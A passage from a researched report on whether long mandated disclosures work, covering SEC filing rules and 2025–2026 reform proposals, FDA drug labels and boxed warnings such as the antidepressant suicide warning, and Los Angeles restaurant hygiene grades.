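These figures undercount readers. Li and Sun note in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* that the logs exclude people who get their information from a company's own website, Yahoo Finance or a Bloomberg terminal. One download by a data service may also serve thousands of subscribers. But such services often reduce the accounts to standard categories and omit the footnotes and prose, which make up most of those 50,000 words.

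### How a price can protect people who do not read

Suppose a company's shares trade at $20. A note deep in its annual report shows that it owes its pension fund more than investors had thought, which makes each share worth $2 less. An analyst at an investment fund reads the note, and the fund starts selling. Anyone else who understands the note can profit by selling above $18, so the price falls to $18. A teacher who buys shares the next day pays that price, so she doesn't overpay even though she has never heard of the pension debt.

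Securities disclosure can work with very few readers. Unlike a shopper reading a software licence, a single fund can trade millions of shares and earn enough from being right to pay for the hours of reading. The company also has a reason to respond, because when its share price falls, managers who own shares lose money and raising new capital costs more.

The protection covers only the price, so the teacher may still lose her savings if she puts them all into one company that later fails. Buyers in a first sale of shares have no market price to rely on, so they depend on the price that the company and its bankers set, usually after asking large investors what they would pay. Buyers of securities that seldom trade also lack a reliable market price.

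Somebody also has to find the documents worth reading. The economists Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected everything in the documents, nobody could profit from studying them, so nobody would. Prices therefore have to lag a little behind the facts so that people can profit from finding them.

The SEC moved companies onto EDGAR, its electronic filing system, in ten groups between April 1993 and May 1996. This allowed Goldstein, Yang and Zuo to compare companies already online with those still filing on paper. *Modern InfoTech and the Democratization of Security Filings*, their NBER paper, covers 3,020 firms and reports that corporate investment rose by 10 percent at companies that moved online. But managers' investment decisions also followed their share prices less closely. A likely reason is that once everyone could see the filings, traders had less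 to gain from doing their own research, so managers learned less from the price.

### Did the securities laws help investors?

The first economists to test the securities laws doubted that they helped investors. In 1964 George Stigler compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from after the SEC's creation. Relative to the market, buyers did little better on average in the later period. Their results varied less, but Stigler thought this might be because the SEC had kept many new companies out of the market. In 1973 George Benston compared listed companies that had published their sales figures before the 1934 Act with companies that started publishing them only because the Act required it. He found no sign that the Act had affected their share prices.

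Benston's comparison could easily have missed an effect. All the companies he studied were listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which had its own disclosure rules, and most already published their sales, so the Act changed little for them. It also took effect during the Depression, when share prices were swinging sharply for other reasons.

A better test came in 1964, when Congress extended the 1934 Act's rules for continuing disclosure from companies listed on exchanges to the larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared these companies with similar listed companies, for which the rules had not changed. In the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply, the most affected companies' shares gained about 3.5 percent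 more than expected. From the first proposal until the law took effect, they gained between 11.5 and 22.1 percent more than the comparison group.

In a shorter version of the study, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) conclude that these benefits substantially outweighed the cost of compliance. Shareholders evidently valued the new rules, which is good evidence against Stigler and Benston, but it is less clear why. The 1964 law also covered shareholder voting and share dealing by insiders, and some of the gain may have come at the expense of managers who could no longer run a company for their own benefit. The study compares companies that had to disclose with companies that previously did not, so it cannot show whether a 50,000-word report protects investors better than a 20,000-word one.

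### Changes that investors miss

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found in *Lazy Prices* (2020) that changes in the wording of company reports help predict later stock returns, which suggests that share prices do not immediately reflect everything in the reports. They used American annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. Most companies copy most of last year's text, so the researchers measured how much each company's reports had changed. They then calculated the return from buying shares in companies whose reports had changed little and betting against those whose reports had changed a lot. After adjusting for risk, the best version of this strategy earned 1.88 percent a month, or more than 22 percent a year.

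Changes in wording usually meant trouble and predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. Yet share prices hardly moved when the reports came out. They fell months later, when the problems appeared in the news or the company's earnings. The information was public and free, but finding it required comparing two long documents, and too few investors did so. In the pension example, the teacher would have kept paying $20 for months until the price fell.

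The 1.88 percent is the highest of several estimates, and trading costs would reduce it. Still, other research supports the same conclusion. Dyer and colleagues cite two studies in which prices reflected less of the information at filing, and drifted more afterwards, when reports were long or hard to read. They cite two more in which small investors held and traded less stock in companies with such reports. Software can easily compare two documents, and companies know that software reads their reports. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that companies avoid words that algorithms count as negative.

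### Shorter prospectuses

In 2009 the SEC began to allow mutual funds to send customers a summary prospectus of a few pages instead of the full one. Beshears, Choi and colleagues tested the change in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2011). They asked Harvard staff to divide money among several stock funds and among several bond funds, and paid them according to how the funds performed. Some participants received full prospectuses and others summaries.

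The summaries had no detectable effect on which funds people chose. Their main benefit was that people reached the same decisions in less time.

Some of the funds charged a sales load, a fee that an investor pays on entry. A good fund might earn this back over a long period, but hardly over one month, when a fund with a 5 percent load would have to beat one without a load by about five percentage points. Participants who knew they would hold the funds for only a month still did not avoid loads. Stating the fee in the summary did not make them understand why it mattered so much.

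The SEC tried layered disclosure for risk factors too. Since 2020, companies whose risk section exceeds fifteen pages have had to add a summary of it. The Commission hoped that companies would shorten the section instead. Atkins said in a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure*, that some may have done so, but that many more kept the long version and put a summary on top. At many large companies the section as a whole got longer. Companies evidently prefer adding a summary to deleting warnings that their lawyers might later need.

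### Whether length hides bad news

Companies might also prefer long documents because readers overlook bad news in them. This motive is hard to detect in real filings, since a company in trouble may have more to explain. Jin and colleagues therefore built a laboratory game in which no one needed to make a disclosure complicated.

In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10, and the receiver had to guess it. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. The sender could not lie but could choose between a simple report, which gave the number itself, and a complex one, which gave up to 20 numbers that added up to it. After each round, both players learned the true number, the sender's choice and the receiver's guess.

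In theory, complexity should disappear from this game through a process economists call unraveling. A sender with a 10 has every reason to report it plainly. Receivers should then realise that a complex report means the number is below 10, and lower their guesses when they see one. That gives a sender with a 9 a reason to report plainly too, and so on down the scale, until only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain from being clear.

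The players did not behave this way. Senders kept their reports to five numbers or fewer less than half the time. As the rounds went on, they tended to report a hidden number of 8 or above simply and to bury one of 3 or below in fifteen or more numbers. When the hidden number was in between, they used fifteen or more about a third of the time. This complexity helped senders because receivers guessed too high when the hidden number was low or middling, and receivers were still doing so in the second half of the game.

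Jin and colleagues trace the mistakes to naivety about complexity and overconfidence. About 13 percent of players were naive, meaning they overestimated the average number behind a complex report. About 34 percent were overconfident, meaning they thought they had done better on an arithmetic test than they had. Overconfidence harms even players who know why senders complicate reports. Someone who hurriedly adds up a long list and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders rarely hide a 7 that way, but an overconfident player trusts the sum. The researchers' statistical model of the guesses reproduced what receivers did with middling numbers only when it included both errors.

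The game shows that length can mislead people even if every word is true, and that experience doesn't quickly correct this. It doesn't show how much of real reports' length is deliberate. Professional analysts have more practice than laboratory volunteers and more time for the calculations, but their calculations are much harder.

Field evidence is less direct. *The information content of 10‐K file size change* (2020) links changes in the size of a company's annual report to its later share returns, and the pattern is broadly consistent with managers hiding bad news.

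Requiring companies to be clear can lead them to disclose less if they are free to say nothing. In an experiment reported in *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), senders could be vague or stay silent. A rule against vagueness made messages easier to interpret, but fewer senders disclosed anything, and silence also misled naive receivers. A rule on clarity therefore works better alongside a duty to disclose.

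### Are risk factors informative?

As an SEC commissioner in 2005, Atkins supported the rule that put risk factors into annual reports. He recalls that the Commission expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The risk factor section is now among the longest in the average report. Although the SEC's rule discourages generic risks, Atkins describes the section as "written by lawyers for lawyers".

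Research suggests that risk sections contain some useful information. Dyer and colleagues found that text about risk was high in boilerplate and repetition, but also that companies with more volatile shares wrote more of it, as we would expect if the text is informative. They cite a study by Hope and colleagues in which more specific risk factors produced larger market reactions and helped analysts assess risk. In *Lazy Prices*, changes to the risk section were among the best predictors of poor returns. Investors can therefore learn something from passages that are specific or new this year. Generic text makes these passages harder to find, which is the problem of overwarning, where trivial risks conceal important ones.

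### The safe harbour for forecasts

Companies have a legal reason to list so many risks. A forecast that turns out wrong can look like a lie in hindsight, and shareholders who have lost money may sue over it. Under a safe harbour that Congress created in 1995, shareholders cannot win damages over a forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the outcome. They also cannot win if they fail to prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false.

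Judges had already developed a similar principle, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. In a 1993 case, investors had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to cover its debts, but also warned at length that it had no operating history and might not earn enough. The bondholders sued when the project ran into trouble. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the warnings addressed the very risk that came true, but added that a vague, general disclaimer would not have been enough.

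The statutory safe harbour has several limits:

- It covers statements about the future and gives no protection for false statements about the past or present.
- It excludes financial statements and a company's first public offering of shares.
- It applies to lawsuits by private investors, so the SEC can still take action.
- The warnings must be specific to the company, and courts have refused to count boilerplate.

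A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Shareholders alleged that the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let them pursue the claim.

The list of risks grows every year, even though these rules as written favour a short list of real dangers. A lawyer drafting the section cannot know which risk will materialise, and leaving one out may deprive the company of its defence, so the lawyer adds another paragraph, which takes almost no effort.

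Outside the safe harbour, disclosure can still help a company in court. The journalist Eisinger describes banks that sold complex securities and put barely intelligible clauses deep in the prospectus. When the securities collapsed, the banks argued that they had disclosed everything the law required. A buyer who received an accurate warning on page 180 has a weaker claim than one who received no warning. Ben-Shahar told Eisinger that disclosure "sanitizes every bad practice", which goes too far, given the limits above.

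Atkins has suggested two remedies. The SEC or the company could keep a separate list of risks that face almost every business, such as natural disasters and new legislation, and the annual report could simply refer to it. Or a new safe harbour could protect companies that leave out the effects of well-publicised events likely to affect most companies. The second remedy addresses the cause of the problem, which is that the existing safe harbour rewards companies for adding warnings. In *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, the law firm Foley & Lardner is unsure how much the new safe harbour would protect companies from lawsuits and SEC enforcement. If lawyers share that doubt, they will probably leave the warnings in.

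### The SEC's moves to cut disclosure

The SEC has tried in 2025 and 2026 to reduce what companies must publish. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, says filing annual reports costs public companies a total of $2.7 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). He also wants more companies to go public.

In March 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending its climate disclosure rules in court, and later that year it held a roundtable on executive pay. In September 2025 it decided to stop blocking share offerings by companies that require shareholders to settle disputes in private arbitration. That decision doesn't change the length of the documents, but it could weaken a check on their accuracy, because fewer disputes would reach a public court.

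A review of all of Regulation S-K began in January 2026. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, supported the review's aims in *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework*. On 19 May the SEC proposed letting many more companies use reduced reporting requirements (Regulatory and Compliance, *Disclosure Reform*).

The SEC issued its proposal on executive pay on 13 November. Under the proposal (SEC, 2026), most companies would report the pay of two executives, instead of the five or more they typically report now. Three tables would replace four, and companies would not have to list perks worth less than $150,000 in total, up from $10,000. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the current rules remain in force. If the SEC adopts the proposal in 2027, most companies will not have to follow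 it until 2029.

Another proposal, which the SEC made on 5 May, would delay information by letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones. Atkins (2026) argues in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses Proposed Amendments for Semiannual Reporting* that the current rules are too rigid and that companies and their investors should decide how often to report. Orrick's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Semiannual Reporting by Reporting Companies* (2026) explains that companies could keep filing quarterly reports if they prefer.

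Investor groups object to less frequent reporting. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that groups representing investment advisers, financial planners and analysts expect wider information gaps and higher costs for clients. Four accounting scholars at the Wharton business school think the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Their concern fits the way prices protect investors. An analyst loses little when a pay table is trimmed, but when reports come less often, outsiders have less to trade on between them, and anyone who buys in the meantime pays a price based on older facts.

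On 16 September the SEC also proposed to drop the "glossy report", the separate annual report that companies send to shareholders (Beyoud 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). The SEC's reason is that the 10-K already contains the financial information. But the glossy report is easier to find and usually easier to read (Pulitzer Center, *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*). Unless companies keep producing it voluntarily, shareholders will be left with the 10-K, which investors in the median company requested nine times on the day it came out.

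## Prescription drug labels

Patients rely on a doctor to decide whether a drug suits them and to pass on the warnings that matter, much as a share price can protect investors who never open the annual report. American drug companies therefore write the label, the main document about a prescription drug, for doctors. Drug labels show what happens to a long disclosure when its intended readers are trained to understand it.

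### Who writes the label and who reads it

The "label" of an American prescription drug is the full prescribing information, which often runs to dozens of pages. It covers approved uses, doses, side effects, interactions and clinical trials. The company drafts the label when it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. FDA staff, who have the trial data, negotiate the wording with the company. The drug cannot go on sale until the agency approves the text, whereas no agency negotiates or approves the text of an AI system card.

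For some drugs, the FDA also requires a leaflet for patients in plainer language, and pharmacies add their own information sheets. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Opportunities for Improving Patient and Provider Engagement About Medication Information* (2025), a study for the FDA, combined a national poll with small discussion groups. In the poll, 58 percent said they typically read the insert, and 78 percent said the important information was easy to find and understand. But more than half of the 30 people in the discussion groups said they did not read everything, and some threw the papers away immediately.

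The foundation also asked patients to look up facts in the papers for their own medicines. Many missed important details, and one woman discovered she had been eating a food she was supposed to avoid. Patients rated their own understanding at 4 out of 5, while health professionals rated their patients' at 2.55. The groups were too small to give reliable percentages, but the exercise is better evidence of understanding than the poll.

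The health professionals in the study did not use the FDA's prescribing information either. They looked drugs up on drugs.com and similar services, which often draw on FDA material, because these were faster. They found the FDA's own information too broad and wanted something they could take in at a glance. Only about ten professionals took part in the focus groups, but if they are typical, the label reaches many doctors through another intermediary, the editors of drug databases. Those editors can make good use of a long document, even if a doctor with a patient in the room cannot.

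### Seventy side effects

In 2011 Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan measured how long the lists of side effects on drug labels had become. As Psychiatric News reported in *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*, they wrote software to extract the side effects from all the labels, more than 5,600, that were on the federal website DailyMed on one day in December 2009. The average label listed about 70 side effects, labels for commonly prescribed drugs listed around 100, and the longest list had 525.

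Such lists are the standard example of overwarning. Researchers record every complaint during a trial, including colds and headaches that patients would have had anyway, and many of these end up on the label. A doctor whose patient develops a rash on a new drug will probably find "rash" on the list, but its presence there is weak evidence that the drug caused it. The one reaction that calls for stopping the drug immediately may be among the other 99.

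According to Better Health, Duke and his colleagues gave some innocent reasons for long lists of side effects. Newer drugs go through more rigorous trials, and widely used drugs generate more reports of side effects. Labels for psychiatric and neurological drugs may be long partly because of the patients who take them. The researchers still thought the excess could overload doctors and make them miss important warnings. But they counted side effects and did not test what doctors noticed, so their study does not show whether long labels cause this harm.

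According to Psychiatric News, Duke wanted the FDA to define which side effects were too minor to list, and to make companies re-examine effects with no clear causal link to the drug. In a commentary on the study, UCSF pharmacists Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo called for warnings on labels to be ranked by importance. Ranking would help even if lists stayed long, because a doctor who read only the first ten warnings would still see the most important ones.

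### The 2006 reform

In 2006 the FDA changed the format of prescription drug labels because doctors had told it that labels were too long and that information was hard to find. Labels in the new format open with Highlights, a summary about half a page long, followed by a table of contents and the full text. Highlights gives the most serious warnings, the approved uses, the dose, the common side effects and any recent major changes. The FDA also moved the sections doctors consult more often towards the front of the full text. In guidance from the same year, it discouraged "exhaustive lists of every reported adverse event, no matter how infrequent or minor".

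The guidance evidently did not reverse the trend. Duke and his colleagues found that labels had grown more complex since 2006. This does not show that the reform made them longer, because the new format applied first to recent drugs, which tend to have been tested in bigger trials.

The reform did shorten one part of the label, the boxed warning (also called a black box warning). This is the FDA's most prominent kind of warning, and companies must print it in a black border at the top of the label. A 2026 article in the policy magazine Regulation compares three versions of the box for the antidepressant Wellbutrin. According to the article, the new format required a more concise box, which Wellbutrin received in 2013.

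But boxed warnings have become common. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* found them on 31.5 percent of 1,164 labels. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, a more recent count, found them on 626 drugs. A doctor who prescribes many of these drugs sees the strongest possible warning every day, so the accumulation problem that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe can affect even a warning of a few lines.

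There is little direct evidence that Highlights, the label summary doctors had asked for, improved prescribing. It may well save time for those who open the label. But almost twenty years after it was introduced, the professionals in the Reagan-Udall study were still asking for at-a-glance information, and were getting it from other sources.

### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, three physicians at Dartmouth, tried a different kind of short document, a one-page table for patients called the drug facts box. It shows what the drug is for and the percentages of people who had each good or bad outcome with the drug and without it.

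The second percentage keeps readers from making the common mistake of overestimating a drug's benefit. If 4 in 100 people have a heart attack over several years without a drug and 3 in 100 have one with it, a company can truthfully advertise a 25 percent reduction. Yet 99 of every 100 people who take the drug get the same result as they would have without it. The box would print both rates, 4 percent and 3 percent, side by side.

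The researchers tested the facts box in two randomised trials, published in 2009. Adults aged 35 to 70 received printed advertisements for two drugs and answered questions by mail. The Doctor Will See You Now reports 231 participants in a trial of heartburn drugs and 219 in a trial of drugs that prevent heart disease. Some participants saw each advertisement with a facts box, while others saw it with the usual "brief summary", a dense page of risks in small print.

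| What participants did | With the facts box | With the brief summary |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that one heartburn drug worked much better | 70% | 8% |
| Recognised that the two heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Identified how much a statin reduced heart-attack risk | 72% | 9% |

In the group without the box, Dartmouth Medicine reports, 65 percent overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

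These effects are far larger than anything in the studies of simplified privacy notices or fund prospectuses. One likely reason is that the box contained new information. The brief summary covered risks and usually gave no figures for benefits, so readers could not tell from it which heartburn drug was better. HCPLive quotes the researchers as saying that "when given the data, most made the right choice". Ben-Shahar and Chilton, by contrast, rearranged facts that were already in the privacy notice. The trials cannot separate the effect of the figures from the effect of brevity. Participants also made a hypothetical choice at home, without a doctor's advice.

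In 2010 Congress told the health department to consider adding such a table to drug labels and advertising. The FDA has never required one.

### The one-page patient leaflet

The agency has been trying to standardise patient leaflets for even longer. It first proposed mandatory patient labelling in 1980, but the incoming Reagan administration withdrew the rule, according to Citeline's *US Patient Medical Information Rule*. In May 2023 the FDA proposed a new version, *Medication Guides*. Companies would write a one-page document in a standard format, called Patient Medication Information, for drugs that people take outside hospital. The agency would approve each document and could waive requirements that would not serve patients.

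The Department of Health and Human Services' *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) classed the rule as a long-term action and gave July 2026 as the date for a final version. The rule missed that date. Craven's *This Week at FDA* (2026) reports that the department moved it to the final stage in August, but the FDA appears not to have issued it by early December.

The page would cover the drug's uses, important safety information, common side effects and directions. That should help with the problems the Reagan-Udall groups described, such as trouble finding out which foods to avoid. But the proposal does not require figures on how well the drug works, so the success of the facts box is only weak evidence that the new leaflet would improve patients' choices.

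For advertising, by contrast, the FDA wants more disclosure. Television advertisements can now mention the major risks and direct viewers elsewhere for the rest. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency plans to propose that broadcast drug advertisements include every side effect and every reason not to take the drug from the approved label. The FDA argues that companies have used the current rule to conceal critical risks. Experts interviewed in RAPS's *Experts* expect the change to make advertisements hard to understand and perhaps too expensive to run. Reading out Duke's average of 70 side effects, at one second each, would take more than a minute.

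### The antidepressant warning

A long list of risks may have little effect on anyone, while a short warning about one frightening risk can have too much. Researchers have argued for twenty years over the most famous example of such a warning.

In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 short trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4 percent of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 percent of those taking a placebo (reviewed in Pies and Dawson, 2026, *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*). None of them died by suicide. The agency ordered a boxed warning that October, and it appeared on labels from 2005.

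Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* describes how the FDA extended the warning to people under 25 in 2007. This time the FDA added that depression itself raises the risk of suicide, which readers need to know to weigh the danger of treatment against that of going untreated. Newspapers and doctors had meanwhile spread the message that the drugs doubled the risk, which was accurate but sounds much more alarming than the equally accurate "two more in every hundred."

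#### What happened to prescribing

One of the most detailed estimates, by Christine Lu and colleagues, appeared in the *BMJ* in 2014. They used the records of 11 American health plans, with about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults, to compare antidepressant use after the warnings with the earlier trend. In the second year, use was 31 percent below the trend among adolescents. It was also 24 percent below the trend among young adults and 15 percent below among older adults, although the warning at that time covered only people under 18.

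The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely in the first weeks of treatment. But a systematic review by Stephen Soumerai and colleagues, summarised in The Hospitalist, found that after the warnings, doctor visits for depression fell by 20 to 40 percent and antidepressant use fell by 20 to 50 percent. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the disclosure had a large effect but was not effective, because fewer visits mean less monitoring.

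Alarming news coverage began before the boxed warning and continued after it, so these studies measure the combined effect of both. Few people outside medicine read the label itself. Doctors, journalists and worried parents told everyone else about it, and the message changed in the retelling. For example, the current US health secretary told Congress that the warning also covers homicidal behaviour, which is wrong, as Pies points out.

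#### Whether suicides rose

Lu and colleagues also looked at poisonings with psychiatric drugs, as a stand-in for suicide attempts. These were 22 percent above the earlier trend among adolescents and 34 percent above it among young adults. Deaths by suicide did not measurably change in any age group.

The stand-in for suicide attempts is weak because it includes some accidental overdoses and misses attempts by other means. Critics pointed out that other measures of suicide attempts among young Americans did not show the same rise. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) examines the research behind claims that the warning caused harm and concludes that the evidence justifies keeping it. The paper also challenges a study that found no added risk in trials of fluoxetine (Prozac), arguing that the study measured suicidality badly.

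Much of the remaining evidence is ecological, meaning that it compares trends across whole populations and does not show whether the people who died were those who went without treatment. One such study linked a fall in American prescriptions to a jump in youth suicides in 2004, but most of the fall came in 2005, when youth suicides did not rise further. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020) argue in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* that opponents of the warning cited such studies misleadingly. In Australia, prescribing to young people and youth suicide later rose together. This is some evidence against the view that more prescribing prevents suicide, though this comparison is also ecological.

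Soumerai's review covered studies from 2003 to 2022 and found abrupt increases in poisonings and suicides. It recommends replacing the box with an ordinary warning further down the label. Soumerai also co-wrote the 2014 study, so the review partly assesses his own work. In an article from the Cato Institute, which publishes *Regulation*, Khan and colleagues likewise argued this spring that the box appears to have increased the risk of youth suicide. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026), in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*, replied that the box "did not kill American children", but accepted that the concern was legitimate. They also have a stake in the dispute, since Hammad led the FDA's original analysis.

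The evidence that treatment fell is much stronger than the evidence that deaths rose as a result. Pies explains that the effect on deaths is hard to establish because suicide is rare, people with severe depression are more likely both to take antidepressants and to kill themselves, and most company trials exclude patients who are actively suicidal. He reviewed 13 studies, most of which followed individual patients, and found an overall protective effect in adults and no increase in completed suicide among younger people.

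The UK medicines agency is meanwhile making its warning more prominent. In October, MHRA (2026) announced a boxed warning for the patient leaflets of all antidepressants, which will direct readers to the information on suicidal thoughts. It also expects companies to put a card in or on the packet explaining how to get help. In 2027, patients will start receiving a separate leaflet on benefits and risks at their first appointment about the drugs. The agency says it does not aim to discourage use. The separate leaflet is closer to embedded information than the American box is, because it gives patients the benefits with the risks at the appointment where they decide, but nobody can yet know whether it will avoid the same overshoot.

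### Removing a warning

In the 1990s more than one in four American women took estrogen, alone or with progestin, partly in the belief that it prevented heart disease and dementia. A trial of more than 26,000 women then linked two types of hormone pill to higher rates of stroke, blood clots and breast cancer. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) describes how prescriptions fell steeply after the first results came out in 2002, including among younger women with menopausal symptoms. The boxed warning came later, so it cannot have caused the initial fall, but it may have helped keep prescriptions low.

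The boxed warning covered all estrogen products, including low-dose creams that the trial had not tested. The women in the trial were 63 years old on average, more than a decade past the usual age of menopause. A few lines could not easily convey how the risk differs by age and product. Manson, a doctor quoted by OPB, said the warning "scares everyone away" and hoped that without it people would pay more attention to the actual findings.

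In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from hormone therapies for menopause. A warning about endometrial cancer stays on estrogen-only therapies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*. The agency had reviewed the literature, convened an expert panel and invited public comments, but some doctors thought the process was flawed, according to Perrone (2025), *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*. By the time the FDA approved the first six revised labels, 29 companies had submitted label changes at its request.

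### Why companies keep adding warnings

A patient harmed by a drug can sue the manufacturer for failure to warn. In most states, the patient must show that the company knew or should have known of the risk, that its warning was inadequate, and that a better warning would have prevented the injury.

Courts in nearly every state apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor. Courts reason that the doctor knows both the drug and the patient. A patient usually has to prove that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did, so a company can win if the doctor testifies that he already knew the risk. These rules give companies a strong reason to put every risk in the document for doctors, and much less reason to make sure patients understand any of it.

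Drug companies have argued that juries should not punish them for using label wording that the FDA approved. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, had gone to a clinic with a migraine and received an injection of Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. Wyeth's label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to use a slow drip instead of the riskier method of injection.

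The Court ruled 6–3 that Levine could keep her award. An FDA regulation lets a company strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change, so Wyeth could have complied with both federal and state law. To escape liability by arguing that it could not comply with both, a company needs "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

The ruling also undid part of the 2006 reform. Manufacturers had feared that patients would sue over any risk that appeared in the full label but not in Highlights. The FDA had tried to reassure them by stating in the introduction to the new rule that its approval of a label overrides most such claims under state law, but the Court gave that statement no weight.

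*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) explained what clear evidence means. More than 500 patients said that Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug, had caused their thigh bones to break, and that Merck had failed to warn of the risk. Merck had proposed a warning in 2008, and the FDA had rejected it, apparently in part because the wording referred to "stress fractures", a milder injury. The Court held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA told the company it would not approve adding that warning to the label. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this.

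A cautious company therefore has reason to propose the warning. In court, it can point to the warning if the FDA accepted it, or to the refusal if the FDA rejected it after seeing all the evidence. A company that proposes nothing has neither defence. The FDA limits this somewhat, because it requires evidence for a new warning and can reject the change, but its staff also have more to fear from a missing warning than from an unnecessary one.

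These rules put little pressure on generic manufacturers, whose drugs fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. Generic manufacturers must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen its warnings themselves, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Supreme Court barred failure-to-warn claims against them. The brand-name company controls the label's length and still faces these lawsuits.

Removing a warning is harder than adding one. A company needs FDA approval first, and if a patient later suffers the injury it described, the deletion will look bad in court. With hormone therapy, the FDA itself asked companies to remove the warnings. It also asked the manufacturers of three newer weight-loss drugs, including Wegovy, to remove a warning about suicidal behaviour. The Medical Letter explains that their labels carried the warning because of risks observed with older weight-loss drugs.

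## Restaurant hygiene grades and toxic release reports

If length were the main problem with privacy notices, prospectuses and drug labels, very short disclosures should work much better. Supporters of disclosure often point to two American examples. Los Angeles County has restaurants post a letter grade for hygiene in the window. The Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database, reports how many pounds of each listed chemical a factory released in a year. Both seem to have changed how restaurants and factories behaved, but it is much less certain that they made anyone healthier.

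### The letter in the window

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. The county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards a month later, and inspectors began issuing them in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years before that, but owners did not have to show customers the results.

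Each inspection starts from 100 points. At the time, the inspector took off 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for signs of cockroaches, 2 for a dirty toilet, and so on. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card showed the number instead of a letter.

Diners see the card at the door, when they can still easily go to another restaurant. If enough of them do, the owner loses money and has a good idea why. Repairing a refrigerator also takes less time than redesigning a car, so every step in the action cycle is quick. Ho (2012) recounts in *Fudging the Nudge* that Fung, Graham and Weil, in their later book, rated restaurant grades one of only two "highly effective" disclosure systems. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated them as a promising exception.

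### Revenue, scores and hospital admissions

Much of that reputation rests on a 2003 study, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, which combined the county's inspection records with restaurants' sales tax records and with hospital admissions across California. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once posting was compulsory, revenue at A restaurants was 5.7 percent higher than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. B restaurants gained 0.7 percent and C restaurants lost 1 percent.

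The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90 during the study, but about 10 of those 15 points came from changes in the scoring rules. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to mandatory grade cards, and some of that may reflect leniency by inspectors. Scores were smoothly distributed before the cards but spiked sharply at exactly 90 afterwards, most likely because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have scored 89.

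Hospital records helped check whether the kitchens were really cleaner, because lenient grading would not reduce admissions. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, and that diners moving to cleaner restaurants did not explain all of the fall. But the numbers were small, with between 309 and 431 such admissions a year in the whole county.

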